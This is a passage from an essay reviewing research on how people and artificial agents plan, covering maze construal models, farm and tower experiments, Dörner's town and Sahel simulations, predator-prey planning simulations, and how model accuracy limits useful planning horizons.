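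Ho and colleagues also checked whether people might remember certain obstacles just from looking at the maze or moving through it. One control group saw the same patterns for the same length of time while waiting for a red dot. Another followed a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's route. The model still explained some of the planners' responses after the researchers accounted for both groups. The researchers also compared the model with ten other predictors, including two based on search algorithms. In the first two experiments, an obstacle's distance from the route predicted awareness better than the model did, but in the other three the model was the best predictor.

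These results are good evidence that people simplify a problem while planning, but not that finding the right simplification is easy. To calculate its predictions, the model plans a route for every possible set of obstacles. Seven obstacles have 128 subsets, so it plans 128 times to determine which obstacles can be ignored. With 30 obstacles it would have to plan more than a billion times. Ho and colleagues write that this exhaustive search isn't meant to describe what people do, and they leave open how people find good construals.

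### Adding obstacles only when they get in the way

Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point out that choosing the best construal beforehand takes more work than planning with every obstacle. They propose a cheaper method:

1. Plan a route as if there were no obstacles except the wall in the middle.
2. Imagine following it, checking the next step against the real maze.
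3. If an obstacle is in the way, add it to the representation and plan a new route from there.
4. Continue until the imagined route reaches the goal, gradually forgetting obstacles that haven't mattered for a while.

This method never represents an obstacle that would have blocked some other route, so it includes fewer obstacles on average than Ho and colleagues' model. Chen and colleagues reanalysed the maze data and ran new experiments in which people predicted where a ball would land after falling through a set of obstacles. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's responses.

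| What the researchers measured | Ho and colleagues' model | Just-in-time model |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for obstacles in a maze | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Obstacles people uncovered with the mouse, one experiment | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| The same, another experiment | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Memory for obstacles in the falling-ball task | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| The same, with scenes designed to separate the models | −0.65 | 0.84 |

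In the last experiment, some obstacles deflected the ball without changing where it ended up. The older model ignores such obstacles because they don't affect the answer, but people remembered them well. This is strong evidence about how people imagine events, but weaker evidence about planning, because the participants didn't have to choose any actions. The mouse experiments are more relevant to planning, and the just-in-time model was clearly better there too.

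The experiments used still scenes with few obstacles, all in view or easy to uncover. Chen and colleagues say that real scenes are often more complex, and that people probably also use what they already know about familiar places. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends Ho and colleagues' approach to a richer task, driving, where a person might consider only the two cars that matter.

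People also need to find subgoals. *Structurally guided task decomposition in spatial navigation tasks* (2023) describes a model that uses distances on the map to divide a route into parts, to reduce the computation planning requires. The model predicted which of two paths most participants would choose in a maze. This way of finding subgoals works only if places that look close together are usually easy to travel between.

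None of this research shows that a hill-climber would be enough. Ho and colleagues' model calculates the best route exactly, and the just-in-time model uses a version of A*, a search that keeps alternatives. People may represent very little of a problem and still search carefully through the part they represent.

### Removed, or only moved?

A good representation can remove some of the difficulty altogether, rather than move it elsewhere. If Blockhead recorded the position of every block, it would have to distinguish 10^56 arrangements. It doesn't need to record every position, because the order of the blocks in a pile of junk doesn't affect how it clears them.

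The rest of the difficulty moves to finding the representation, which is often done beforehand. Chapman worked out in advance that a tower should be built from the bottom up. Evolution gave animals eyes that pick out objects and edges, and a driver learns to see a bend in the road over many hours of practice. Moving the work can still be worthwhile. If finding a representation takes a million steps of computation and then saves a thousand steps on every task, the savings equal the initial work after a thousand tasks. In an unfamiliar situation, though, the agent may have to find a new representation on the spot, which itself requires search. From work on programs that play video games, Vera and Simon concluded that the greatest difficulty is in learning, when a system has to reorganise what it knows into a more useful form.

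The Psi hypothesis becomes circular if "the right representation" means whatever makes planning easy, as stored distances to water would for Dörner's steam engine. It is then true of every problem that has a solution, including chess. Someone could label every winning chess position with the number of moves needed to force checkmate, and a player who could see the labels would win from any of these positions by always moving to the position with the lowest number. Such labels exist in principle, but calculating them for all of chess would take far more work than playing a good game.

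For a fair test, researchers would have to fix the representation beforehand, but that alone wouldn't exclude Nilsson's sensors. They would also have to define a good representation without mentioning planning. They could use the representation a vision system learned while training for another purpose, or they could require the same representation to work for many goals, including some its designer didn't know about. The second option would rule out Nilsson's sensors but probably allow Chapman's markers.

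They would also have to count the resources that perception uses. Chen and colleagues do part of this when they compare methods by subtracting two penalties from a plan's usefulness, one for the computation used in planning and one for the number of objects represented. The just-in-time method scored best under most combinations of penalties. Ho and colleagues' method scored best only when there was no penalty for computation and a low one for representing objects. But the comparison includes no penalty for looking at the maze, and it leaves out whatever the brain had to learn before it could see the maze as separate obstacles.

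In *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models*, Zhu, Li and Zhu (2026) ran roughly the right kind of experiment on artificial agents. Each agent learned to turn images into lists of numbers and to predict how its actions would change them. Every agent used the same planner, which tried out many action sequences in the learned model, kept those that seemed to end nearest the goal, and generated similar ones. The researchers varied only a training penalty that made the agent represent movement as a straighter path, so they could measure straightness without knowing whether it would help. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

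| Task | No penalty | Best setting | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving between two rooms | 90 | 99 | 99 |
| Moving a cube | 77 | 87 | 87 |
| Reaching with a jointed arm | 82 | 88 | 84 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 95 | 95 | 21 |

The representation clearly matters a great deal, and one that is nearly ideal for one task can be useless for another. The claim that straighter is better failed for the T-shaped block. However, the penalty affected the agent's predictions as well as its representation, so the experiment doesn't fully separate their effects.

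Zhu and colleagues kept the kind of planner fixed and changed the representation. A direct test of the Psi hypothesis would instead compare different planners on the same representation. If a thorough planner then did much better than a hill-climber on everyday tasks, defenders of the hypothesis couldn't attribute the difference to perception.

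## How do people plan, and how far ahead?

Psychologists can't observe planning directly, so they write several planners as computer programs, give people a task, and work out which program is most likely to have made the same choices. This comes close to the test the Psi hypothesis needs, because every program works from the same display the participants see.

### A farm on an alien planet

Prystawski, Mohnert and colleagues (2020), in *Resource-rational models of human goal pursuit*, tested hill-climbing directly. Participants ran a farm on an imaginary planet. In each of ten rounds they could raise or lower four inputs, such as nutrients and pesticides, to bring five measurements close to their targets. The screen displayed the current values and an arrow for every causal link, labelled with its strength. The task was much like Minsky's black box with dials, except that people could see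 the wiring. The final score was

√(D² + 0.01 E),

where D is the distance from the target after the last round and E is the sum of the squares of all the inputs used. A lower score is better.

The hill-climbing model changes the inputs in whatever direction reduces the distance fastest, and chooses the size of the change based only on the next round. The optimal model works backwards from the last round to find the best inputs for all ten. Other models ignore or underestimate some of the causal links, and two very crude ones serve as baselines. The researchers recruited 180 people and analysed data from the 111 who passed the attention checks and didn't report misunderstanding the task.

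| Model | Rounds it looks ahead | Estimated share of people | Participants it fitted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal planning | All | 1% | 0 |
| Full planning, ignoring some links | All | 27% | 35 |
| Hill-climbing | One | 36% | 33 |
| Hill-climbing, ignoring some links | One | 17% | 19 |
| Hill-climbing, underestimating some links | One | 12% | 14 |
| Adjusting a few inputs at random | None | 5% | 5 |
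| Doing nothing | None | 2% | 5 |

When several models describe a participant about equally well, the estimated shares count that participant partly towards each model. Hill-climbing had the largest estimated share, with an 89% probability that it describes more people than any other single model, but it came a close second in a simple count of best fits. The evidence that people plan only a short way ahead is stronger than the evidence that they use plain hill-climbing, because one of the three models that look one round ahead was the best fit for 66 of the 111 participants.

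People did badly, with a median score of 116, compared with 4.7 for the optimal model and about 515 for doing nothing (lower is better). The participants whom hill-climbing described best had a median of 162, while those who seemed to ignore some links but plan all the way to the end had a median of 112. So on this farm, simplifying the problem and looking far ahead worked better than considering every link and looking one round ahead. Ho and colleagues' maze experiments also suggest that people simplify a problem before planning.

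The study supports the claim that many people plan only a short way ahead. It is weaker evidence that their algorithm is simple, because few people could calculate the steepest direction through four inputs and five measurements in their heads. A standard method from control theory solves the problem exactly, but the problem wasn't easy for people, who were far from the solution. The models looked either one round ahead or all the way to the end, so the study must have matched anyone who looked three rounds ahead to a model that didn't describe them.

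*Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (Singhi, Mohnert and colleagues, 2023) describes a later experiment with a farm on which hill-climbing is a particularly poor strategy. One of the farm's five measurements, Crowding, grows exponentially if the farmer leaves it alone and eventually becomes uncontrollable. A hill-climber tries to improve all five measurements at once and deals with Crowding too slowly. A program searched for the most helpful subgoal and found that it was to bring Crowding to zero and another measurement, Space Worms, close to its target before doing anything else. With that subgoal, simulated hill-climbers improved their score from 0.07 to 0.70.

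The same subgoal helped people much less. Among 302 participants, the average score was 1.33 with the subgoal and 1.23 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those with the subgoal did use significantly fewer resources. The participants without a subgoal also scored far above the simulated hill-climbers. They had passed a practice round, which may explain part of the gap, but some probably noticed for themselves that Crowding had to come first.

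### How a decision tree grows

Most models of human planning fall somewhere between looking one step ahead and looking all the way. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (2026), review models in which a person builds a decision tree. The present situation is the root, each possible action is a branch, and each branch leads to a predicted situation with branches of its own. Because the tree grows exponentially with depth, the models build only part of it, by repeating four operations:

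1. Expand: choose a situation in the tree and predict what each action there would lead to.
2. Evaluate: estimate how good each predicted situation is, and update the estimates of the moves that lead to it.
3. Prune: drop branches that look bad, and never return to them.
4. Stop if further thought seems unlikely to be worthwhile, and take the best first action found so far. Otherwise, go back to the first operation.

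The five-line hill-climber is the smallest version of this procedure, because it expands the present situation once and then stops.

The models differ mainly in which position they expand next. Some use best-first search, the method that the planner FF falls back on. Suppose a player in a board game has two possible moves, which look worth 6 and 5 points. A hill-climber would play the first move immediately. Best-first search instead expands it and finds three possible replies, which would leave positions worth 7, 4 and 1. The opponent will choose the reply that leaves 1, so the first move is now worth only 1, and the search expands the second move next.

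People can plan without searching to the end of the game or task. In one model that Kuperwajs and colleagues describe, a person searches to a certain depth and then relies on habit, using past experience to judge the situations where the search stops.

Mental simulation is also slow. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that recordings of the brain's magnetic activity show a step-by-step process that takes roughly 800 milliseconds per situation. Other recordings show sequences with only 40 to 200 milliseconds between steps, and researchers don't yet know whether the fast and slow processes have different functions.

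### Refusing to look past a loss

People prune, though not always sensibly. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012), 46 volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen. From each box, they could press one of two keys to move to one of two others, and every move won or lost a known amount. They had to choose a sequence of two to eight moves that earned as much as possible. A few moves lost a large amount, which was 70, 100 or 140 depending on the group. The largest gain was 140 in every group, and it often came right after a large loss.

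Someone who stops imagining a sequence of moves at a large loss overlooks the gain that follows. In the group that could lose 140, this did not reduce winnings, because there was always an equally good route that avoided the loss. It reduced winnings substantially in the group that could lose 70, since losing 70 and then winning 140 leaves a profit of 70. Yet people in all three groups stopped searching after large losses to about the same extent. For 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated chance of stopping the search was higher after a large loss than after other moves.

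With three moves to make, volunteers in the 70 group usually accepted the early loss and collected the gain. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain. Dislike of losing doesn't fully explain this. Huys and colleagues estimated that the volunteers weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but a model with pruning still fitted better with that weighting included.

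A model that searches the whole tree predicted 77% of the volunteers' choices, and one with pruning and a learned attraction to boxes that had paid well before predicted 91%. So these people often looked several moves ahead and shortened the search with a crude rule. This supports a simple algorithm for one step of planning, deciding which branches to drop. Dörner built something similar into Psi, whose agents consider fewer branches when their needs are strong.

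The task is easy for a program that works backwards from the last move. With six boxes, two keys and eight moves, it needs at most 96 small sums. People seem to have found the task hard partly because they searched it as a tree. A full tree for eight moves contains 510 predicted situations, which would take almost seven minutes at 800 milliseconds each. Many of its branches repeat calculations because they pass through the same box with the same number of moves left.

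### Better players look further ahead

Six boxes leave little room for skill. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions. The paper's model scores a position by counting patterns that could become four in a row, then applies best-first search and prunes weak branches. To imitate lapses of attention, it also leaves out some patterns at random before each move.

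The model, fitted separately to each of 40 players, predicted 41% of their moves exactly, on a board with up to 36 squares to choose from. It also predicted, less precisely, how long they thought and where they looked. Van Opheusden and colleagues compared it with 22 alternatives and found that removing the tree search made the predictions worse. This is evidence against plain hill-climbing, even with a good heuristic, as an account of how people play.

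Thirty other people then played five sessions against computer opponents. Their average strength rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale, best known from chess. According to the model, deeper planning accounts for about 36 of those points and overlooking less for 46, with no improvement in how players weighed the patterns. Their planning depth rose by about one move. Among 1,000 randomly chosen users of a phone app who had played at least a hundred games, depth also rose by nearly one move. They played faster as they improved, so they weren't just thinking for longer.

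The model estimates planning depth at four to six moves, counting both players' moves, but this figure is uncertain. Players reported looking less far ahead, and earlier studies found lower numbers. The model often continues searching after its choice has stopped changing, and the estimates fell when the researchers made it stop earlier. It also plans the later moves only loosely. Depth increased with practice across these variations, so that finding is more reliable than the estimate of depth itself.

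Looking further ahead doesn't help much if the player overlooks patterns. When 30 participants had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, their estimated planning depth increased with the time available, but they played no better. According to the model's estimates, they overlooked more patterns when they had more time, which cancelled out the benefit of searching deeper.

Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, connect these experiments with an old dispute about whether experts mainly recognise patterns or mainly search. Kuperwajs and colleagues trace the dispute to Adriaan de Groot, who in 1946 asked chess players to think aloud. He found no difference between strong and weaker players, but the strong players were better at rebuilding a position from memory. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon found that players remembered real positions better than scrambled ones, which suggests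 that they store familiar groups of pieces. But some later experiments found that experts do search more deeply, and that time pressure or counting backwards hurts experts more than it hurts beginners.

The two explanations are compatible. In another experiment by van Opheusden and colleagues, stronger players were better at rebuilding the specific patterns that the model uses to evaluate positions. A player who recognises patterns quickly can evaluate more positions per second, and so search deeper in the same time. If that is right, people with better perception also search more. Under the Psi hypothesis, by contrast, an agent with good perception needs little search.

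### Thinking where it pays

A short planning horizon may be a sensible way to save effort. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe models in which a person repeatedly decides whether to think about one more possible situation or stop and act. Thinking further is worthwhile only if it might change the choice and the likely improvement justifies the time and effort.

To test this, psychologists ask participants to choose a route through a web of places, each hiding a gain or a loss. Clicking on a place reveals what it holds, but each click takes three seconds. The clicks show which places participants considered and in what order. In a web where routes were three moves long, participants earned on average only 0.9 points less than the most anyone could expect to earn with the same number of clicks, and 4.9 points more than random clicking would have earned. About 82% of their clicks continued a route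 that looked best so far, compared with 52% of random clicks.

People also changed their method to suit the web. Another version had four separate paths of five places each. When large gains and losses could occur only in the first place on each path, people tended to check the first places and then move. When large gains and losses could occur only at the far ends, people followed a path all the way down. In a version that let them click anywhere, many began at the end and worked back. Someone who saw only the first of these webs might conclude that people can look just one step ahead.

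These results are evidence against a fixed short planning horizon, but they show that planning only a short way ahead can be efficient. The algorithm is also more flexible than hill-climbing. But people had some habits that didn't fit the best strategy, such as preferring to start near the beginning of a route even when places further along were equally informative. The conclusion is also limited because waiting three seconds for a click is only a stand-in for mental effort, and clicking may change how people plan.

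Kuperwajs and colleagues report a study of planning outside the laboratory, based on millions of online chess games. The researchers used a chess engine to compare the move a shallow search would choose with the move a deep search would choose. Players spent longer on positions where the deeper search would gain more, and stronger players did this more consistently.

The same reasoning could explain why the farmers didn't plan further ahead. They could have scored much higher by planning all ten rounds, but the bonus for doing so was at most one dollar, after half an hour of work. Prystawski and colleagues' results don't show whether people were unable to look further ahead or thought it wasn't worth the trouble.

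### Choosing what to build first

When Minsky calculated how much work subgoals save, he left out the work of finding them. Binder, Mattar and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Select Subgoals That Balance Immediate and Future Cognitive Costs*, studied that work with towers of virtual blocks. Participants had to fill a given outline exactly, and they couldn't move a block once they had placed it. A careless start could leave a gap that no block would fit. A subgoal was a rectangular part of the tower to complete first, and the researchers scored it as

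U = P − λC,

where P is the share of the tower it completes, C is the number of situations a best-first search examines to find a way of building it, and λ is the weight given to saving effort.

In simulations with 500 towers, a greedy program that always took the highest-scoring subgoal reached a dead end on 68%. A program that also considered the next subgoal reached a dead end on only 17%. On the towers that every method could solve, planning the blocks without subgoals required examining about 1,340 situations, while the greedy program examined 14 and the one that looked further ahead examined 9.

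Those savings are smaller than they look, because choosing the subgoals also takes work. The greedy program had to evaluate about 111 candidates per tower, and the other program about 1,141. If evaluating a candidate meant planning how to build it, choosing the subgoals could take more work than using them saved.

People seem to have a quicker way to judge how hard a part is than planning it in full. When 79 participants saw two parts of equal size and had to pick the one that seemed easier to complete quickly, they chose the easier one 73% of the time. They took under seven seconds on average, while an earlier group had needed about ten to plan just one such part. That is too little time to plan both parts completely, so they probably made a rough estimate, perhaps by imagining the first few blocks.

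Binder and colleagues then asked whether people consider only the next part. Two groups of 100 people chose which part of a tower to build first, then had to finish the tower. The options were about equally hard but left different amounts of difficulty for later. In both groups, models that included later effort explained the choices better than the greedy model did. But about a quarter of the participants said they rarely or never considered later parts, and no model came close to explaining all the predictable variation. The experiment supports a fairly short planning horizon, measured in subgoals that can each contain many blocks. It also shows why a horizon of one subgoal is risky when people can't undo their actions. The experiment required people to divide the tower into rectangles, so it is unknown whether they would do this on their own.

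### What the laboratory supplies

In all these experiments, the researchers told people the goal, the available actions and, in most cases, exactly what each action would do. Kuperwajs and colleagues add that participants usually learn such tasks quickly and have little reason to care about them. Outside the laboratory, much of the difficulty may lie in noticing a problem, deciding what would count as solving it, and guessing how other people will react.

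For testing the Psi hypothesis, this is partly an advantage, because the researchers supplied both the goals and a complete description. Planning still wasn't always simple. The farmers ended far from their targets, and the board-game players improved partly by searching deeper. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that a complete description isn't necessarily the right one, since someone could see a diagram of the farm with all its arrows and still not know to deal with Crowding first.

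The choice of tasks is a greater problem for testing the word "most" in the hypothesis. Van Opheusden and colleagues wanted a game in which strong play requires thinking several moves ahead, and Binder and colleagues made mistakes permanent to push people to plan. Such tasks help researchers learn how people plan, but they exclude errands that people complete without thinking ahead. To estimate how common those errands are, researchers would have to record what people do on ordinary days and work out, for each task, how much worse the result would have been if the person had looked only one step ahead.

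## In which environments does looking further ahead pay?

Running errands is at one extreme of real-world planning, and governing a town is close to the other. Dietrich Dörner, who developed Psi theory, spent decades studying how people handle problems like governing a town. Starting in the 1970s, he and his colleagues asked people to manage simulated towns, companies and regions, where a measure that helps this year may cause a disaster ten years later.

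### A town called Lohhausen

In the best-known of these experiments, participants governed a small town called Lohhausen for ten simulated years. *Basic Topics and Approaches to the Study of Complex Problem Solving* (Buchner, 1995) reports that the simulation had more than 2,000 linked variables and took eight two-hour sessions, while *Complex Problem Solving* (Dörner and Funke, 2017) gives a total of ten hours. Participants could change taxes, working conditions, housing policy and much else, but were told only to make sure the town prospered. They couldn't see the variables, so they had to ask an experimenter for every fact they wanted.

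In his 1983 lecture *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität* ("Thinking and Acting in Uncertainty and Complexity"), Dörner compared the most and least successful participants. The least successful worked like a repair service. They dealt with whichever problem was most conspicuous and dropped it as soon as another stood out more. The most successful first worked out what they wanted for the town. They stayed with each topic longer and backed up their main decisions with supporting ones, such as arranging the money for a building programme.

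The repair-service method resembles hill-climbing because it means always choosing the most visible immediate improvement. But comparing the two extremes exaggerates the usual differences between people. It also doesn't show what caused what, since someone whose town is already failing has more emergencies to jump between.

### Cattle, flies and grass

*Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making* (Dörner and Güss, 2022) describes 24 kinds of error from three other simulations. In one, Moro, participants spend twenty simulated years advising a group of about 500 semi-nomads in the Sahel, who live on millet and cattle. Participants can ask about 45 variables and take 25 kinds of action, but they get no list of the actions.

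One team learned that the Moros had too little water and too many tsetse flies, which make cattle sick. The team immediately drilled deep wells and sprayed insecticide. The early results were all good, but the growing herd then ate all the grass and destroyed the vegetation, which couldn't recover.

A second team's spraying was holding the fly population steady, but the team stopped because the count had barely changed in a year. The flies then multiplied, with catastrophic results for the cattle. To avoid this mistake, an agent has to compare the result of spraying with what would have happened without it, which requires a model of how flies breed.

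A third team calculated that 1,000 cattle would produce 250 calves a year, more than the 150 animals the Moros slaughtered, so it sold the rest of the herd. It had forgotten that young cattle don't breed, that sleeping sickness kills some of the herd, and that a growing population eats more. It later had to buy cattle to get back to the roughly 2,800 the Moros needed.

Growth is hard to manage by looking only one year ahead. Suppose a herd of 2,000 cattle grows by 25% a year on pasture that can feed 5,000, and the owners can sell at most 500 animals a year. If they start selling now, the herd stays at 2,000, because sales equal births. If they wait a year, the herd reaches 2,500 and then gains 625 a year, so selling 500 a year no longer stops the growth, and the herd passes 5,000 in the tenth year. A planner looking one year ahead at the start would have seen no reason to sell, because the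 pasture could easily feed 2,500.

### Bad planning or bad models?

These results are awkward for the hypothesis that most real-world planning is simple, especially since they come from the psychologist who developed Psi theory. The participants were adults with time to think, and some were professional managers, yet steps that looked sensible often had disastrous results.

A defender of the hypothesis can answer that the participants failed before they began to plan. The team that drilled the wells didn't consider that more water would mean more cattle and less grass. If its model lacked that link, the team would have drilled the same wells after a deeper search. The hypothesis also assumes that the agent has suitable goals, whereas Lohhausen's mayors had to work out their own.

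Dörner and Güss sort 24 kinds of error by stage, which gives this answer some support. Nine concern noticing problems, setting goals and gathering information, and six concern explanation and prediction. Seven concern planning, deciding and acting, and two of those consist of overplanning or putting off decisions. The last two concern checking results. However, Dörner and Güss didn't count how often each kind of error occurred.

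Better evidence comes from an experiment by Beckmann that Buchner describes. Participants controlled a small system with three inputs and three outputs. Some saw it as an abstract machine with dials and gauges. Others saw it as a cherry tree, with water, light and warmth as inputs and cherries, leaves and insects as outputs. Although both versions used the same equations, people learned how the machine worked but learned nothing about the tree, presumably because they held on to their existing beliefs about trees. A planner with the correct equations would have faced the same search in both versions, which suggests that the difference came from people's models of the system.

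But this answer weakens the hypothesis. If having the right representation now includes knowing how a well will affect the grass years later, it includes most of what makes the Moros' situation difficult. A correct model isn't always enough either. On Prystawski and colleagues' simulated farm, people could see every causal link and still finished far from their targets.

Dörner and Güss blame motivation more than limited thinking ability. They argue, using Psi theory, that people act to protect their feeling of competence. For instance, some groups spent 90 minutes of a three-hour session gathering information before making any decision, which postponed the risk of failure. This is plausible, but Dörner and Güss inferred the motives from watching people and didn't test them separately. Buchner reports an experiment by Hesse and colleagues that did vary motivation. People controlled the same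 simulated epidemic better when they believed it was smallpox than when they believed it was influenza.

The word "most" also leaves room for exceptions to the hypothesis, such as governing a town, which few organisms do. In his lecture, Dörner said that people who feel helpless plan as little as possible and take the first action that looks usable. He thought this was sensible when facing a sabre-toothed tiger but not when the warning arrives by telex. Simple planning may have been good enough for most of what our ancestors did, but less adequate once people built societies in which everything affects everything else.

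### What the simulations measure

Psychologists have long disagreed about what performance in these simulations means. Early studies found that intelligence tests didn't predict success when participants couldn't see how the system worked. Dörner and Funke write that success in Lohhausen depended instead on staying calm and switching easily between analytic and holistic thinking. Buchner describes later findings on intelligence as much less clear. He also reports that a questionnaire about feeling in control correlated with success mainly when people filled it in afterwards, already knowing how well they had done.

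*Diskussionsrunde zum Themenheft „Komplexes Problemlösen“* (Funke, Buchner and colleagues, 1999) is a panel discussion in which the participants debated the method with Dörner. Joachim Funke objected that the scenarios seemed arbitrary and made reliable measurement difficult. Regina Vollmeyer added that people who do well in one simulation may do badly in another, and that nobody knows exactly how the tasks differ. Dörner answered that psychologists should study how people think rather than their final scores, and that small formal systems were a return to experiments with meaningless material.

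In *Dynamic systems as tools for analysing human judgement*, Funke (2001) recommended building simulations from explicit equations so that researchers could compare results from different tasks. But in 2017, Dörner and Funke wrote their first joint paper after more than forty years of controversy, and agreed that the small linear systems in many tests were too simple to count as complex problems.

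The main difficulty in using Lohhausen to study lookahead is that nobody knows the best possible result, so a bad outcome can't show how much a longer planning horizon would have helped. In *Learning in dynamic simulation games; using performance as a measure*, Bakken (1989) found that people who did well in an investment game talked about its future states, while those who did badly were less likely to. Bakken concluded that planning is necessary when a system's short-term and long-term behaviour diverge. This conclusion is reasonable, but people who understood the game better may simply have had more to say about its future.

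### A prey animal thinks ahead

Simulations let researchers vary how much an animal plans while keeping its goal and knowledge the same. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) simulated a prey animal crossing a grid to reach safety while a predator hunted it. In worlds that represented land, they varied the number of obstacles, which blocked both animals' view, and in open worlds that represented water, they varied how far the prey could see.

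The planning prey used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures and mostly explores the promising branches. The prey simulated its own moves and the predator's, took one step, and planned again. It could simulate up to 5,000 states, enough to look about six moves ahead, while the shortest route to safety took fourteen. The habit-driven prey chose from paths that had kept the planner alive before, favouring those that had worked best. It then followed its path to the end, whatever the predator did.

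| World | Survival with planning compared with habit |
|---|---|
| Open water, at every range of sight | No significant difference |
| Land with few obstacles | No significant difference |
| Land with a medium number of obstacles | Significantly higher with planning (p < 0.0001) |
| Land with many obstacles | No significant difference |

In open worlds, the planner nearly always kept to the edges, so a remembered path worked just as well. Worlds dense with obstacles also had few good routes. With a medium number of obstacles, the world had patches of open ground next to patches of cover, as in a savanna. There the planner could hide behind an obstacle or lure the predator the wrong way. The right move depended on where the predator went, so no fixed path was reliable.

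This comparison puts habit at a disadvantage, because the habit-driven prey couldn't react to the predator at all. A reactive animal with a rule such as "if the predator is in view, move behind the nearest obstacle" might have done much better without predicting anything. Mugan and MacIver also compared planners that simulated different numbers of states, which is better evidence about lookahead because all of those planners could react. Here too, simulating more states helped most on land with a medium number of obstacles.

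Planning helped only when the prey could see far enough. When Mugan and MacIver limited the prey's sight to five cells or fewer in the most varied worlds, the planner did no better than a habit-driven animal with normal sight. They suggest that planning became more valuable when vertebrates moved onto land, where they could see about a hundred times further. *A short natural history of mental time travels* draws the same contrast between water and land. Most of what a fish can see is already within striking distance, so a fast escape reflex is more useful to it than planning.

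Even in savanna-like worlds, the prey didn't have to plan all the time. Mugan and MacIver built hybrid prey that followed habits in poorly connected areas and planned only when entering or crossing well-connected ones, where they had more options and faced more uncertainty. Their survival rate wasn't significantly different from that of prey that always planned.

### When a longer plan is worse

Mugan and MacIver gave their prey a complete map and an accurate model of the predator's behavior. Most real agents have worse models, and errors accumulate as a plan gets longer. Suppose an agent predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and a single wrong prediction ruins the plan. A five-step plan then works 77% of the time, a ten-step plan 60%, and a twenty-step plan 36%.

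Suppose the agent can either take a certain reward of 5 on the next step or follow a ten-step plan that its model predicts will earn 8. If it relies on that prediction, it will choose the plan, which earns only 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 on average. An agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't consider the plan, so it takes the 5 and does slightly better.

Comparing more plans adds to the problem, because the agent picks the plan that looks best, and a plan may look best because of a mistake. Suppose the agent's map shows a false shortcut in one plan in a thousand, at random. An agent that compares ten plans has a 1% chance of finding a false shortcut. An agent that looks three steps ahead, with ten actions at each step, compares 1,000 plans and has a 63% chance of finding at least one.

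*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies agents that learn a model of their environment from limited experience. Such an agent can set its planning horizon with a discount factor γ below 1. A reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, so the agent looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is ten steps if γ is 0.9 and a hundred if γ is 0.99.

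When an agent has little data, planning with a γ well below 0.99 can give better results, even if researchers will judge the agent by its rewards over about a hundred steps, which corresponds to a γ of 0.99. Jiang and colleagues proved a limit on how much the agent can lose. One part of the limit comes from shortsightedness and shrinks as γ rises, while the other comes from errors in the model, and grows with γ but shrinks as the agent collects more data. The best γ therefore rises as the model improves. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a flexible statistical model fits the noise in a small sample. With a longer horizon, more policies can look optimal, including some that look good only because of errors in the model.

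Dörner and Güss saw something similar in a team that ran a simulated chocolate company. The team worked out a detailed production and sales strategy with many medium-term and long-term goals, but couldn't adapt it to what happened. Replanning after every step limits the damage because the agent doesn't keep following a plan that has already failed. But the agent can still choose the wrong next step if its model is bad.

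### The effective horizon

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) measures how much lookahead a task requires. It uses 155 environments from common tests of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. These include Atari games, a set of newer video games called Procgen, and simple grid worlds. In any given state, an action always had the same result, and no run lasted more than 200 steps. A program listed every state, up to tens of millions in one environment, so the researchers could calculate the best actions exactly.

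A very crude rule is optimal in 104 of the 155 environments, or about two thirds. The rule is to choose the action that gives the highest total reward on average if every later action is completely random.

The crude rule also helps explain when learning succeeds. PPO, a popular learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 95 environments. The rule is optimal in 80 of those, but in only 24 of the 60 where PPO did not find one in that time.

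The rule can fail when a good route requires several precise steps. For example, an agent might have to choose between a safe road worth 3 and a ledge worth 10. Once on the ledge, it must choose correctly between two moves three times, or it falls and gets nothing. Random moves succeed one time in eight, so the ledge appears to be worth 10/8 = 1.25, and the rule picks the road. If the agent instead considers every sequence of three moves and assumes random moves only after that, its best sequence steps onto the ledge and makes the first two choices correctly. That leaves one choice to chance, so the ledge appears to be worth 5, and the agent takes it.

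Laidlaw and colleagues turned this method into a measure. Their algorithm tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m random continuations, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average. If A actions are available at each step, the effective horizon is

H = the smallest value, over all k, of k + log_A(m_k),

where m_k is the number of continuations the algorithm needs for at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. In an environment that lasts T steps, the algorithm needs T²A^H steps of experience in total. H therefore measures work as well as depth. With ten actions, looking one step ahead with 1,000 continuations gives 1 + 3 = 4, the same as looking four steps ahead with one continuation each.

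Suppose only one sequence of ten actions earns a reward. The correct first action has the highest average reward, but random continuations find the reward only about once in a billion attempts, so H is close to 10. If every correct action earns a point, H is much smaller, even if the agent receives all its points at the end. A task is therefore hard for this method when random behaviour almost never reveals which first action was better, and a delay alone doesn't cause that.

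Estimates based on the effective horizon predicted PPO's learning time well. Their rank correlation with the number of steps PPO needed was 0.81, compared with 0.24 for a worst-case estimate. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the worst-case estimate is about 10^25 steps of experience, but PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million. The effective horizon there is at most 10.2.

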